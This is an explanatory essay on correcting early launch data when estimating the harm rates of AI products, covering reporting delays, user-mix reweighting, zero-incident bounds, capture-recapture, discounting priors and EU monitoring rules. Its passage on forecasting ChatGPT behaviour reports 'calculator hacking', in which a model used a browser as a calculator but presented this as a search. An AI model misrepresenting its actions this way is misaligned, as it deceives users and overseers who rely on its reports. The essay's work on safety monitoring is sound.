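Recent periods look safer than they were because some of their harmful events have not been recorded yet. If a company knows what share of events it usually records within a given time, it can correct for this by dividing the number recorded so far by that share. For example, if it usually records 40% of events within 30 days, and 30 days after launch week it has recorded 12 events from that week, it can expect about 12 / 0.4 = 30 in total.

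Each week needs its own correction, because later weeks have had less time for reports to arrive. In this invented example, the apparent improvement comes entirely from reporting delay.

| Week of the event | Records so far | Share recorded by now | Expected final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40% | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 30% | 30 |
| 3 | 6 | 20% | 30 |
| 4 | 3 | 10% | 30 |

The estimates are uncertain even if the shares are exactly right. Because of chance, 12 records are compatible with a final number of about 16 to 52. Zero records can't be scaled up, but at a share of 40% the expected final number could still be as high as about 7.5. The correction also misses events that nobody will ever record.

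Thirty days after launch, a new product's reporting delays are poorly known because nobody can have observed one longer than 30 days. The 12 records could have an average delay of 10 days whether 3 more reports are still to come or 300. The company therefore has to use the delay pattern from an older product, which may not fit launch conditions. If extra attention means the company actually records 60% of events within 30 days, the final number will be 20, not 30. If people take longer to recognise an unfamiliar harm, the share might be 20% and the final number 60.

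Estimating the final number of reports requires knowing how the delays are distributed as well as their mean. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues report a mean delay of 170 days. The curve they fitted implies that half of reports arrive within about 17 days and 59% within 30 days, while a few take years. With a simpler exponential curve that has the same mean, only 16% would arrive within 30 days. If 12 reports had arrived by day 30, the estimated final number would be about 20 on the fitted curve and 74 on the exponential one.

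Even the fitted curve is doubtful, because it implies that about 82% of reports arrive within six months, while the researchers chose a six-month correction period on the basis that 95% do. The mean may also include follow-up articles, since the 75 incidents had 565 reports in total and a lawsuit can make news years after a crash.

Reporting delays also differ greatly between harms. For deepfake incidents recorded after 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days. A correction based on delays for self-driving cars would therefore give far too high an estimate of deepfake incidents not yet reported. Abraham and colleagues capped their deepfake correction at five times the latest month's count. The cap prevents absurd estimates when there are few records, but it makes the estimate too low if fewer than a fifth of the reports have arrived.

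Counting events by the date of the report instead of the date of the event can reverse the apparent trend. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving car incidents declined over time when they counted by report date. When they counted by incident date, they estimated an increase of 44% every 37 months with one model, but found no significant trend with a straight-line fit.

A company can wait for late reports instead of estimating how many are missing. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, leave a three-month gap before analysing incident data. On the fitted curve for self-driving cars, about a quarter of reports would still be missing after three months. A company can also compare the launch with a later period using only records that arrived within 30 days of the event. This works if reporting speed stays the same. If the share recorded within 30 days falls from 60% to 40% as attention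 fades, 30 events in each period will produce 18 records at launch and 12 later, so events will appear to have fallen by a third when their number hasn't changed.

The company can measure its own reporting delays once enough time has passed. If the number of recorded launch-week events has grown from the early 12 to 25 a year later, the company recorded about 48% of them within 30 days. That figure comes too late to use for that launch, but it is a better starting point for the next one than delays from a different industry.

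## Correcting and discounting early data

Even after a company adjusts for late reports, its launch data still describe the users and conditions at launch. If the company can measure changes in the user mix or in how likely events are to be recorded, it can correct for them. If it knows only that conditions differed, it can discount the early data by giving them less weight than the same amount of data from routine use.

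Suppose a chatbot has 1 million sessions at launch, divided among three groups of users.

| | Developers | General users | Minors | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions at launch | 800,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Share of launch sessions | 80% | 19% | 1% | 100% |
| Recorded harms | 16 | 19 | 6 | 41 |
| Recorded harms per 100,000 sessions | 2 | 10 | 60 | 4.1 |
| Share of later sessions | 30% | 60% | 10% | 100% |

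With the later mix, the same three rates give an average of 12.6 recorded harms per 100,000 sessions, about three times the launch figure, although nobody's risk has changed.

The records may not show all of this increase. If the company records 60% of harmful events at launch, the true rate is 6.8 per 100,000 at launch and 21 with the later mix. If it records only 30% of them by the time of the later mix, the recorded rate rises by about half, from 4.1 to 6.3 per 100,000, while the true rate triples.

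### Reweighting to the later user mix

Standardisation means recomputing a rate as if the user mix were that of routine use. For *m* groups, the formula is:

standardised rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*r*ₘ

Each *r* is a group's rate at launch and each *w* is its share of sessions in routine use. In the example, the weighted sum is 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 12.6. The company can get the same answer by weighting each launch session by its group's share in routine use divided by that group's share at launch. A minor's session then counts ten times, a general user's about three times and a developer's 0.375 times.

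The company has to know which group each session belongs to. Suppose half of the minors claim to be adults. Their harms are then counted under general users, which raises that group's apparent rate from 10 to 11.3. The standardised rate is 10.9 instead of 12.6 because hidden minors make up a larger share of the "general" group later than they did at launch.

Standardisation also needs launch data from every group, preferably a lot of it. The six records from minors supply almost half of the standardised rate. That rate, unlike the uncorrected launch rate, describes the right population, but it is less precise. Allowing for chance, it could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 20, compared with about 3 to 6 for the uncorrected rate.

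Finally, rates within each group must stay the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which uses this kind of reweighting to test machine-learning models, gives an example of how it can fail. Weighting by stable user attributes corrects for a change in who the users are, but not for a change in what similar users do. If 16-year-olds start asking a chatbot about self-harm instead of homework, giving their homework sessions more weight doesn't help.

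*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested both kinds of change on classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. When 30% of requests were outside the system's scope, a rule chosen for the old mix of requests was right in only 75.3% of the cases it answered. Reweighting to the exact new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. When the requests stayed the same but the correct outcomes changed, reweighting could not help because the mix had not changed. Only newly labelled cases helped, and they were slow to reveal the problem. When the change was small, checking 2,000 cases detected it only 11.3% of the time.

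A company can make the third condition more plausible by dividing users into finer groups, for example by tenure as well as age, but each group will then have fewer records. The heavy-user correction and the estimator for novelty effects deal with changes that standardisation by age or occupation misses, though both were designed for software tests on an existing product.

### The medical counterpart

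Drug researchers often correct for channelling with propensity scores, which estimate each patient's probability of receiving a drug from characteristics such as age and earlier illnesses. Comparing patients with similar scores removes differences in those characteristics. But if prescribing habits change during the study, a single scoring formula may not fit any period well. Calendar-time propensity scores use a separate formula for each period.

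Dusetzina, Mack and Stürmer (2013) studied 20,626 people in Florida who started newer antipsychotic drugs between 2001 and 2005 in *Propensity Score Estimation to Address Calendar Time-Specific Channeling in Comparative Effectiveness Research*. In late 2003, the FDA warned that these drugs could cause metabolic problems, and medical societies soon named olanzapine as one of the riskiest. Over the study period, doctors became less likely to give olanzapine to patients with high blood pressure or high cholesterol, but its use in patients with diabetes did not clearly change.

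The separate scores made the patient groups more alike in 23 of 32 comparisons. But they hardly changed the estimated risk of heart disease on olanzapine relative to the other drugs, which was 0.97 with ordinary scores and 0.93 with separate ones. Dusetzina and colleagues suggest that differences they could not measure may explain why.

The published 95% confidence intervals, 0.81 to 3.18 and 0.77 to 3.04, are suspiciously lopsided. The upper limits seem to have been exponentiated twice and should probably be about 1.16 and 1.11. The narrower intervals would make the study stronger evidence that the choice of score made little difference here. But the shift in prescribing was modest, so the study doesn't show that the choice never matters.

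### A test on ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has tested how well one model's traffic predicts the next model's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. They used the share of bad answers as a forecast for the new model, and after release they compared the forecasts with what happened.

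The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of this error does not seem to have come from a change in what people asked. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release, so that only the simulation could be wrong, and most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect simulation, the largest error from the change in what people asked would have been a factor of about 2.5.

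This is encouraging for standardisation, but the study probably understates the problem for a new product. GPT-5.4 inherited an established product's users from GPT-5.2, so the mix was unlikely to change as much as it does after a first launch. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data. It measured bad answers, as judged by another model, rather than harm to people.

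Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, but the simulation beat this simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half. Rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that. Williams and colleagues conclude that recent traffic may be a better basis for forecasts than a longer history.

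OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. It also warns that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Many serious harms are probably rarer than that.

### When there are no incidents

Standardisation helps little when a company has recorded no harms, since reweighting zeros still gives zero. The company can instead calculate the highest harm rate at which recording none would be unsurprising.

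Suppose each session has a probability *q* of producing a recorded harm, and sessions are independent. The chance of no records in *n* sessions is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

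If the example chatbot had no recorded harms in its 1 million launch sessions, the upper bound on the rate of recorded harm would be 0.3 per 100,000 sessions overall but 30 per 100,000 for minors, who had only 10,000 sessions. The company would have good evidence that recorded harm is rare among launch users as a whole, but the rate for minors could still be a hundred times the overall bound.

Dividing these bounds by the recording probability gives bounds on true harm.

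| Recording probability | Upper bound, all sessions (per 100,000) | Upper bound, minors (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 |

If the recording probability could be close to zero, there is no useful upper bound. Similarly, *Missing data as data* points out that a report of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence than the same report from 10% of them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

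It is also doubtful that the sessions are independent. If 200 minors account for the 10,000 sessions, and harm depends mostly on the person, the effective sample size is closer to 200 than to 10,000. Under the rule, up to 1.5% of minors could then be harmed.

Sometimes an upper bound is too high to be useful. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe a drug trial in which none of the 6,000 patients developed liver failure over six months. The upper bound on the rate is 1 case per 1,000 patients a year. If liver failure normally affects 1 in 100,000 people a year, the trial has ruled out only an increase of more than a hundredfold.

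Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some questions produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing none.

### Changed operating profiles

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines an operational profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Reliability figures measured under one profile don't necessarily apply to another. This matters a great deal for nuclear power stations, where computers must shut down the reactor in an emergency. Engineers test these systems with thousands of simulated emergencies, but one kind may be more common in practice than in the tests.

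Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how much a failure-free record is worth after such a change. Suppose group *i* had *nᵢ* failure-free sessions and will account for a share *pᵢ* of future use. At 95% confidence, the unknown failure probabilities *qᵢ* can be any that satisfy:

*q*₁*n*₁ + *q*₂*n*₂ + … + *q*ₘ*n*ₘ ≤ 3

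This is the rule of three with a separate probability for each group. The future failure rate is *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*q*ₘ. It is highest when all the undetected risk is in the group with the least early data relative to its future share, so the upper bound is:

3 × the largest value of *pᵢ*/*nᵢ*

In the chatbot example, that group is minors. Their later share is 0.1 and they had 10,000 sessions, so the bound is 3 × 0.1/10,000, or 3 per 100,000. This is ten times the original bound of 0.3 per 100,000 because minors' share of use has grown tenfold. A million failure-free sessions under the launch mix therefore give the same bound as about 100,000 under the later mix.

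Adding up separate bounds for the three groups, weighted by their later shares, would give a higher figure of about 4.1. The combined bound is lower because it is less likely that all three groups are dangerous and had no incidents by chance than that one group is.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests, of which only 6 cover the rarest type of emergency. When future use matches the tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per 1,000 demands. If the rare type grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to about 51 per 1,000 by their formula, or 40 by exact calculation. With 300 extra tests of the rare type, the bound after the same change would be about 2.2 per 1,000.

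A company could use the same approach before it opens a chatbot to more minors. With another 90,000 failure-free sessions from that group, the example's bound would fall from 3 to about 0.95 per 100,000, and general users would become the limiting group. Simulated sessions would count only if they resembled real ones, and a tester pretending to be 14 may not behave like a 14-year-old.

The formula covers only changes in the mix of groups, and assumes that each group's failure probability stays the same. It also requires the groups to be defined in advance. Launch data may include very few examples of a kind of use that nobody thought to count separately, such as long conversations late at night.

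*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, an earlier paper by one of the same researchers (Bishop, 2002), considers how often each part of a program's code runs. In a simple case, a program splits into two branches of equal length. If early use sends 99% of runs down one branch and later use divides them equally, the bound on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. If early use had been evenly divided, the bound would not have risen. This is a good argument for deliberately varying early use, but it relies on faults sitting in identifiable lines of code, which a language model's faults generally don't.

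A simpler method is to correct early data using past launches. *Accounting for realities when estimating the field failure rate of software* (2001) uses a calibration factor to represent the mismatch between test and field conditions. An AI company could similarly take an earlier product and divide its later harm rate by its harm rate at launch. If the result was 2.5, the company could multiply the next product's launch rate by 2.5 to estimate its later rate. This factor would include effects the company can't measure separately, but one or two past launches are a poor basis for it, especially if the next launch has different prices or access rules.

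### Estimating the recording probability

In a seeded test, staff plant a known number of harmful cases and count how many the monitoring system records. If it records 120 of 200, the estimated recording probability is 0.6, with a 95% range of about 0.53 to 0.67. Similarly, in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) used a system with known faults to examine how errors in the assumed pattern of use affected software reliability models.

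Planted cases have to be as hard to detect as real ones, and reviewers must not recognise them. If staff write blatant examples, the test will overstate the recording probability and therefore understate true harm. Seeding also tests only the steps the planted cases go through. It can show whether a classifier flags a scam message, but not whether a victim would realise that AI was involved and complain.

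A random audit does not require planted cases. Reviewers read a random sample of sessions, identify the harmful ones and check how many were already in the records. But harm is rare. At the example's true rate of 6.8 per 100,000, reviewers would have to read 100,000 sessions to find about seven harmful ones, which is too few to tell a recording probability of 0.6 from one of 0.3.

Automatic labels can make an audit more efficient. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on a method that combines a model's labels for many cases with human labels for a few. Suppose a classifier flags 12 sessions per 100,000 across all traffic. In a random sample of 100,000 sessions, it flags 13, but reviewers judge only 7 to be harmful. The classifier overcounts by 6 in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all traffic is 12 − 6 = 6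 per 100,000. The correction removes the classifier's bias on average, whatever its cause, if the sample is random and the reviewers are right. But reviewers can miss harm that happens outside the conversation, and the gain in precision is small if the classifier often disagrees with them.

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete sources. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they caught and marked some, released them, and later checked how many of a second catch had marks. If one source has *n*₁ events, the other has *n*₂, and *m* events appear in both, the estimated total is:

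*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If the second source recorded a fair sample of all events, the share of its events that also appear in the first source shows how complete the first source is.

*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French hospital over six months. A review of hospital records found 445 cases, and the national database of spontaneous reports had 36. Because 27 cases appeared in both, the estimated total was 445 × 36/27 = 593, with a 95% range of 485 to 702. Doctors had therefore reported about 6% of cases, even though reporting is mandatory for them.

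In the chatbot example, suppose a classifier found 34 of the launch harms and user complaints revealed 14, with 7 in both. Together they found 41 different harms, and the estimated total is 34 × 14/7 = 68. The recording probability is then 41/68, or about 0.6. But with an overlap of only 7, the total could easily be anywhere from the known 41 to about 100.

Capture–recapture works only if both sources use the same definition of harm, cover the same period and population, and identify shared events correctly. The sources must also be independent, which is harder to ensure. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that if being in one source makes an event more likely to be in the other, the estimated total is too low. This is likely for a chatbot, since blatant harms are easier for both classifiers and users to notice. If staff look up the logs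 after every complaint and add what they find, the overlap will be larger still. If a classifier blocks a conversation early and the user sees no reason to complain, the estimate can instead be too high.

A company with only two sources can't test whether they are independent from the data alone. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore strongly recommends using at least three. A random audit is a good choice for one of them, because it selects sessions regardless of how obvious the harm is.

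The probability that an event is recorded can also differ between groups. Rey and colleagues estimate that doctors reported 10.5% of kidney injuries that began outside the hospital but 3.0% of those that began inside it. More than half of the reported injuries were the most severe grade, compared with 17.7% of the unreported ones. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimates that 22.6% of work injuries among people in insecure jobs were missing from both registers, compared with 15% among those in standard jobs.

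Such differences matter when the user mix changes. Suppose the chatbot company records 60% of harms to developers and general users but only 30% of harms to minors, who may be less willing to complain. The 60 harms recorded per 100,000 sessions with minors then represent 200 real ones, not the 100 that a 60% recording rate would imply. The standardised true rate is 31 per 100,000 instead of 21. The company should therefore correct each group's rate for under-recording before standardising.

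### Giving early data less weight

Sometimes a company knows that the launch was unusual but can't say which groups or conditions made the difference. It may then want to use the early data cautiously alongside newer data. The power prior is a standard way of doing so, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that represents what is known about a quantity before the new data arrive. The power prior builds this from the old data:

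prior for the harm rate ∝ (likelihood of the early data)^*a* × initial prior

The likelihood measures how well each possible harm rate fits the early data, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The weight *a* is between 0, which discards the early data, and 1, which treats them as equal to new data. The initial prior usually adds very little. For incident counts, the resulting estimate is simple:

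(*a* × early incidents + later incidents) / (*a* × early sessions + later sessions)

Suppose a company recorded 4 incidents in 2 million launch sessions and 9 in 1 million later ones. If it gives the launch data a weight of 0.2, they count as 0.8 incidents in 400,000 sessions. The combined estimate is then 9.8 incidents in 1.4 million sessions, or 7.0 per million.

| Weight on launch data | Estimated incidents per million | 95% interval |
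|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.3 to 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 3.3 to 12.0 |
| 0 | 9.0 | 4.1 to 15.8 |

Giving early data less weight makes the estimate depend more on later data and widens its uncertainty interval. If the launch window was unrepresentative, the wider interval reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

Discounting is much less useful when the company has only launch data. The estimate is then 4*a*/2*a*, which equals 2 per million at any weight above zero. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.2 widens the interval from about 0.5–4.4 to 0.02–8.1, but the estimate inside it is still wrong. The interval also widens in both directions, as if the launch data were as likely to overstate the danger as to understate it. A company that knows its extra staff prevented harm at launch has a reason to raise its estimate, which discounting doesn't do.

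How much weight to give the early data was an open question for years. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions:

*a* = *d* / (2*ND* + *d*)

*N* is the number of early observations, and *d* is the number of quantities being estimated. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the early and later data differ per observation. If they don't differ, *D* is zero and the early data should get full weight.

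If the true rates in the example are 2 and 9 per million, *D* is about 0.000004 per session and the best weight is about 0.06, which would make the estimate 8.3 per million. The formula is an approximation for large samples, so it is only a rough guide with this few incidents.

More importantly, the early data are never worth more than *d*/2*D* observations, however large *N* becomes. In the example, this limit is about 125,000 sessions, whether the company collected 2 million or 200 million at launch. Reznik also shows that using a large, mismatched early data set at full weight can be far worse than using no early data.

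To use the formula, a company needs to know *D*, which depends on the later rate it is trying to estimate. Reznik points out that a rough value is enough, because predictions get only slightly worse if the weight is off by a factor of two. Past launches could provide such a value.

The company could instead treat the weight *a* as another unknown and estimate it from the data. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, show that this approach can never fully pool the early data with the later data, even when the two periods agree, though it can discard the early data completely. This flaw is fairly harmless for safety monitoring, since it wastes some good data but doesn't create false confidence.

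Reznik finds that discounting all the early data works better than using a smaller sample at full weight. This holds when the smaller sample comes from the same conditions as the rest. The finding does not count against using only the last two weeks of a launch if most of the extra staff have left by then and prices are normal.

The two periods also have to measure the same thing. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) notes that the ordinary power prior doesn't account for outcomes recorded on different scales. A fall in the recording probability causes a similar problem. If the company recorded 60% of incidents at launch and 30% later, the true rates are about 3.3 and 30 per million, a much larger gap than the records suggest. The company should correct for the change in recording before choosing a weight for the early data.

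### Bounds on what remains

Some errors can't be corrected because the necessary data don't exist. If the chatbot had been closed to minors at launch, the company would have no rate for them. It could still write the later recorded rate as 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × *x*, or 6.6 + 0.1*x*, where *x* is the unknown rate for minors. If *x* is between 10 and 200 per 100,000, the overall rate is between 7.6 and 26.6 per 100,000. The width of that range depends entirely on what the company assumes about *x*.

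The company can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose it would delay opening the service if recorded harms exceeded 15 per 100,000. The overall rate would pass that threshold if the rate for minors were above 84 per 100,000. The company can then ask whether evidence from similar products makes such a high rate for minors plausible, which is easier than estimating the rate from nothing.

Records with too little detail create a similar gap. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor for a self-driving car that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" is compatible with anything from zero to four missed dangers. They show that even people who try to use such coarse data conservatively can reach dangerously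 optimistic conclusions. An AI company has the same problem if its log doesn't distinguish harmless questions that a filter blocked from harmful requests that it let through.

When several quantities are uncertain, the company can give each a range and combine the ranges, a simple form of what epidemiologists call quantitative bias analysis. In the original example, the best estimate of later harm was 21 per 100,000 sessions. Suppose the recording probability at launch could have been from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose also that fixes could halve the harm rate within each group, or that practised misusers and the loss of extra staff could triple it.

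| What the company allows for | Later harmful events per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| New user mix only | 21 |
| Uncertain recording as well | 16 to 32 |
| Changed rates within groups as well | 8 to 95 |

The final range doesn't account for random variation, which would widen it further, and it is only as reliable as its assumptions. It can still settle some decisions. If the company's limit is 5 harmful events per 100,000 sessions, the system exceeds it at every value in the range. If the limit is 50, launch data can't show whether the system meets it, however many sessions they cover.

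## What laboratories and regulators should do with early data

A company usually has to decide whether to end a waiting list, drop a filter or reassign extra reviewers before it has any data from routine use. Launch data may justify tightening safeguards but be too weak to justify loosening them. The strength of the evidence for either decision depends on how many incidents the company should have expected to record.

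### Silence and alarms

Suppose a system is either safe or unsafe, and that during the launch window an unsafe one would produce 5 recorded incidents on average and a safe one 0.5. If incidents occur independently, the chance of recording none when *λ* are expected is *e*^−*λ*. That is 0.7% for the unsafe system and 61% for the safe one, so recording no incidents is 90 times as likely if the system is safe. A company that began with even odds and recorded none should be about 99% confident that the system is safe.

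Now suppose the expected number of incidents is 0.5 for the unsafe system and 0.05 for the safe one. The chance of seeing no incidents is then 61% for the unsafe system and 95% for the safe one, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1 in favour of safety. If the company sees no incidents, its confidence that the system is safe should rise from 50% to 61%.

Alarms work differently. The table compares no recorded incidents with at least one.

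| Expected records (unsafe system / safe system) | No records | At least one record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0.5 | 90 to 1 for safety | 2.5 to 1 for danger |
| 0.5 / 0.05 | 1.6 to 1 for safety | 8 to 1 for danger |
| 0.05 / 0.005 | 1.05 to 1 for safety | 10 to 1 for danger |

When few incidents are expected whether or not a system is safe, an incident is strong evidence that the system is unsafe, but the absence of incidents is almost no evidence that it is safe. This doesn't hold for every launch. In the first row, a record of exactly one incident favours safety by 9 to 1, because an unsafe system would probably have produced more.

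Launch conditions can move a company from the first row to the second. If extra staff, inexperienced misusers and reporting delays together remove nine tenths of the records, the expected number of recorded incidents falls from 5 to 0.5 for an unsafe system and from 0.5 to 0.05 for a safe one. The company often doesn't know whether this has happened, and even a little doubt matters. If there is a 10% chance that launch conditions hid nine tenths of the incidents, the chance of recording none is 6.7% for an unsafe system and 64% for a safe one. A safe system is then only about 10 times as likely as an unsafe one to have no recorded incidents, down from 90 times.

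The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose loosening the safeguards on an unsafe system does 20 times as much damage as keeping unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. The company should then loosen them only if the odds that the system is safe are better than 20 to 1. Starting from even odds, the absence of an alarm meets that standard in the table's first row but not with the 10% doubt. By the same standard, a 5% chance of danger is enough reason to keep or add safeguards, and the chance is far higher than that after any alarm in the table.

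### False alarms, excuses and the cost of waiting

Publicity can create false alarms, as it may have done with the reports of suicidal thoughts on GLP-1 drugs. Suppose it adds an average of 0.5 mistaken reports in the second row, whether or not the system is safe. The chance of at least one report is then 63% for an unsafe system and 42% for a safe one, only 1.5 times as high. If investigators can weed out the mistaken reports, a confirmed incident is again 8 times as likely with an unsafe system as with a safe one. A company should therefore respond to unchecked reports with an investigation and minor, reversible precautions, and save more disruptive measures for confirmed harm.

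Attention also makes an absence of reports stronger evidence of safety. If it doubles the probability that a problem is recorded, an absence of reports in the second row favours safety by 2.5 to 1 instead of 1.6 to 1.

Discounting early data can also become an excuse for ignoring bad news. A company with six incidents in its first month can blame provocative journalists, careless beginners or a fault it has since fixed, and any of these may be true. But the company can test each explanation. If beginners were the problem, people who join later should have a similar incident rate in their first month, and the rate should fall as they gain experience. If a fix solved the problem, the inputs that caused the incidents should no longer cause them. If an explanation fails its test, the company shouldn't use it to discount the data.

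It also helps to decide before launch how much weight to give early data, and to apply that weight to good and bad results alike. A company that would dismiss early incidents as unrepresentative can't then treat their absence as proof of safety.

The company can also decide beforehand what it will do about each kind of incident. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when paired with standardised corrective actions. They also want companies to make a senior member of staff, with a dedicated team, accountable for risks after release. That person would be a natural choice to approve any decision to discount early data, since the product team has more to gain from discounting it.

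The most serious objection to waiting is that people die or miss out on benefits in the meantime. Suppose that expanding a medical AI tool would save 10 lives a month if the tool were safe, but cause 30 deaths a month if it were unsafe. The company is 90% sure that it is safe, and one more month of data would settle the question. Waiting that month means an expected 9 fewer lives saved (0.9 × 10). It also prevents an expected 3 deaths (0.1 × 30) for every month the company would otherwise have taken to notice the harm. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the company would have taken more than three months to notice.

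This objection holds against waiting for its own sake. A year of data collected with extra staff on duty is still weak evidence about what happens without them. The company learns more, and can expand sooner, if it withdraws the extra staff from part of the service.

### How medicines law treats newness

The EU's 2010 reform of medicines law introduced additional monitoring, mainly for medicines with a new active substance and for new biological medicines. These medicines go on a public list, normally for five years, and their leaflets display an inverted black triangle and ask people to report side effects. The aim is to raise the chance that a side effect is recorded while a medicine is new, as Britain's Black Triangle guidelines did in Weber's time. Anyone who compares a listed medicine with an older one has to allow for this difference in reporting.

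The same reform set a default schedule for periodic safety reports. Manufacturers report every six months during the first two years on the market, once a year for the next two years, and every three years after that. Regulators can set a different schedule for a particular substance. The reports must include sales volumes and an estimate of the number of people exposed, so regulators can estimate rates of reported harm.

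Japan's intensified vigilance ends after six months, however many patients have taken the drug.

A 2007 US law based the timing of a drug safety review on exposure as well as time. It required the FDA to summarize the harm reports on a new drug 18 months after approval or after 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. Congress removed this requirement in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

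Waiting until both the time and exposure thresholds are met avoids two different mistakes. If a drug has only 400 patients after 18 months, a record with no cases of a given harm rules out only rates above about 1 in 133, by the rule of three. With 10,000 patients, such a record would rule out rates above about 1 in 3,300. Another drug might reach 10,000 patients in two months, but a harm that takes six months to develop could not yet have appeared.

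That rule is sensible for relaxing precautions but bad for finding harm. A popular drug could have millions of users after 18 months, and a regulator would want to look at the reports long before then. Regulators therefore need frequent early reports as well as the later review.

The gap between time and exposure is wider for a popular chatbot, which can reach a million users before anyone has used it for a week. An exposure threshold for AI therefore has to specify how long the people counted have been using the system. Time and exposure thresholds can also both miss a change in who uses a product, because the first 10,000 patients to take a drug may all be adults.

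### What AI rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes two main monitoring duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 72 requires them to establish and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

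Both articles formally apply from 2 August 2026, but they probably have little practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main requirements for those systems. These provisions now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

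The transitional rules leave a larger gap for early monitoring. A high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore spend its whole launch window and years of routine use without these duties. Ending a free trial or dismissing the extra reviewers would not bring the tool under the Act, because neither changes its design, even though either could greatly change its harm rate.

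The same regulation dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans, to give providers more flexibility to suit monitoring to their organisations. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, advises companies to align their monitoring and incident procedures with that guidance, so the template could still influence many companies.

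Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards if they can readily produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The safeguards must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report. A provider therefore can't defend weak safeguards just because it has received no complaints.

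Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or show compliance in other ways. Measure 3.5 of the Code covers monitoring after release.

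Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 72 and Measure 3.5 both require companies to collect and analyse relevant data from internal and external sources, but neither prescribes a method of analysis. A company could satisfy the wording with either a raw count of incidents or a rate adjusted for exposure, user mix and reporting delay, and the two could lead to opposite conclusions.

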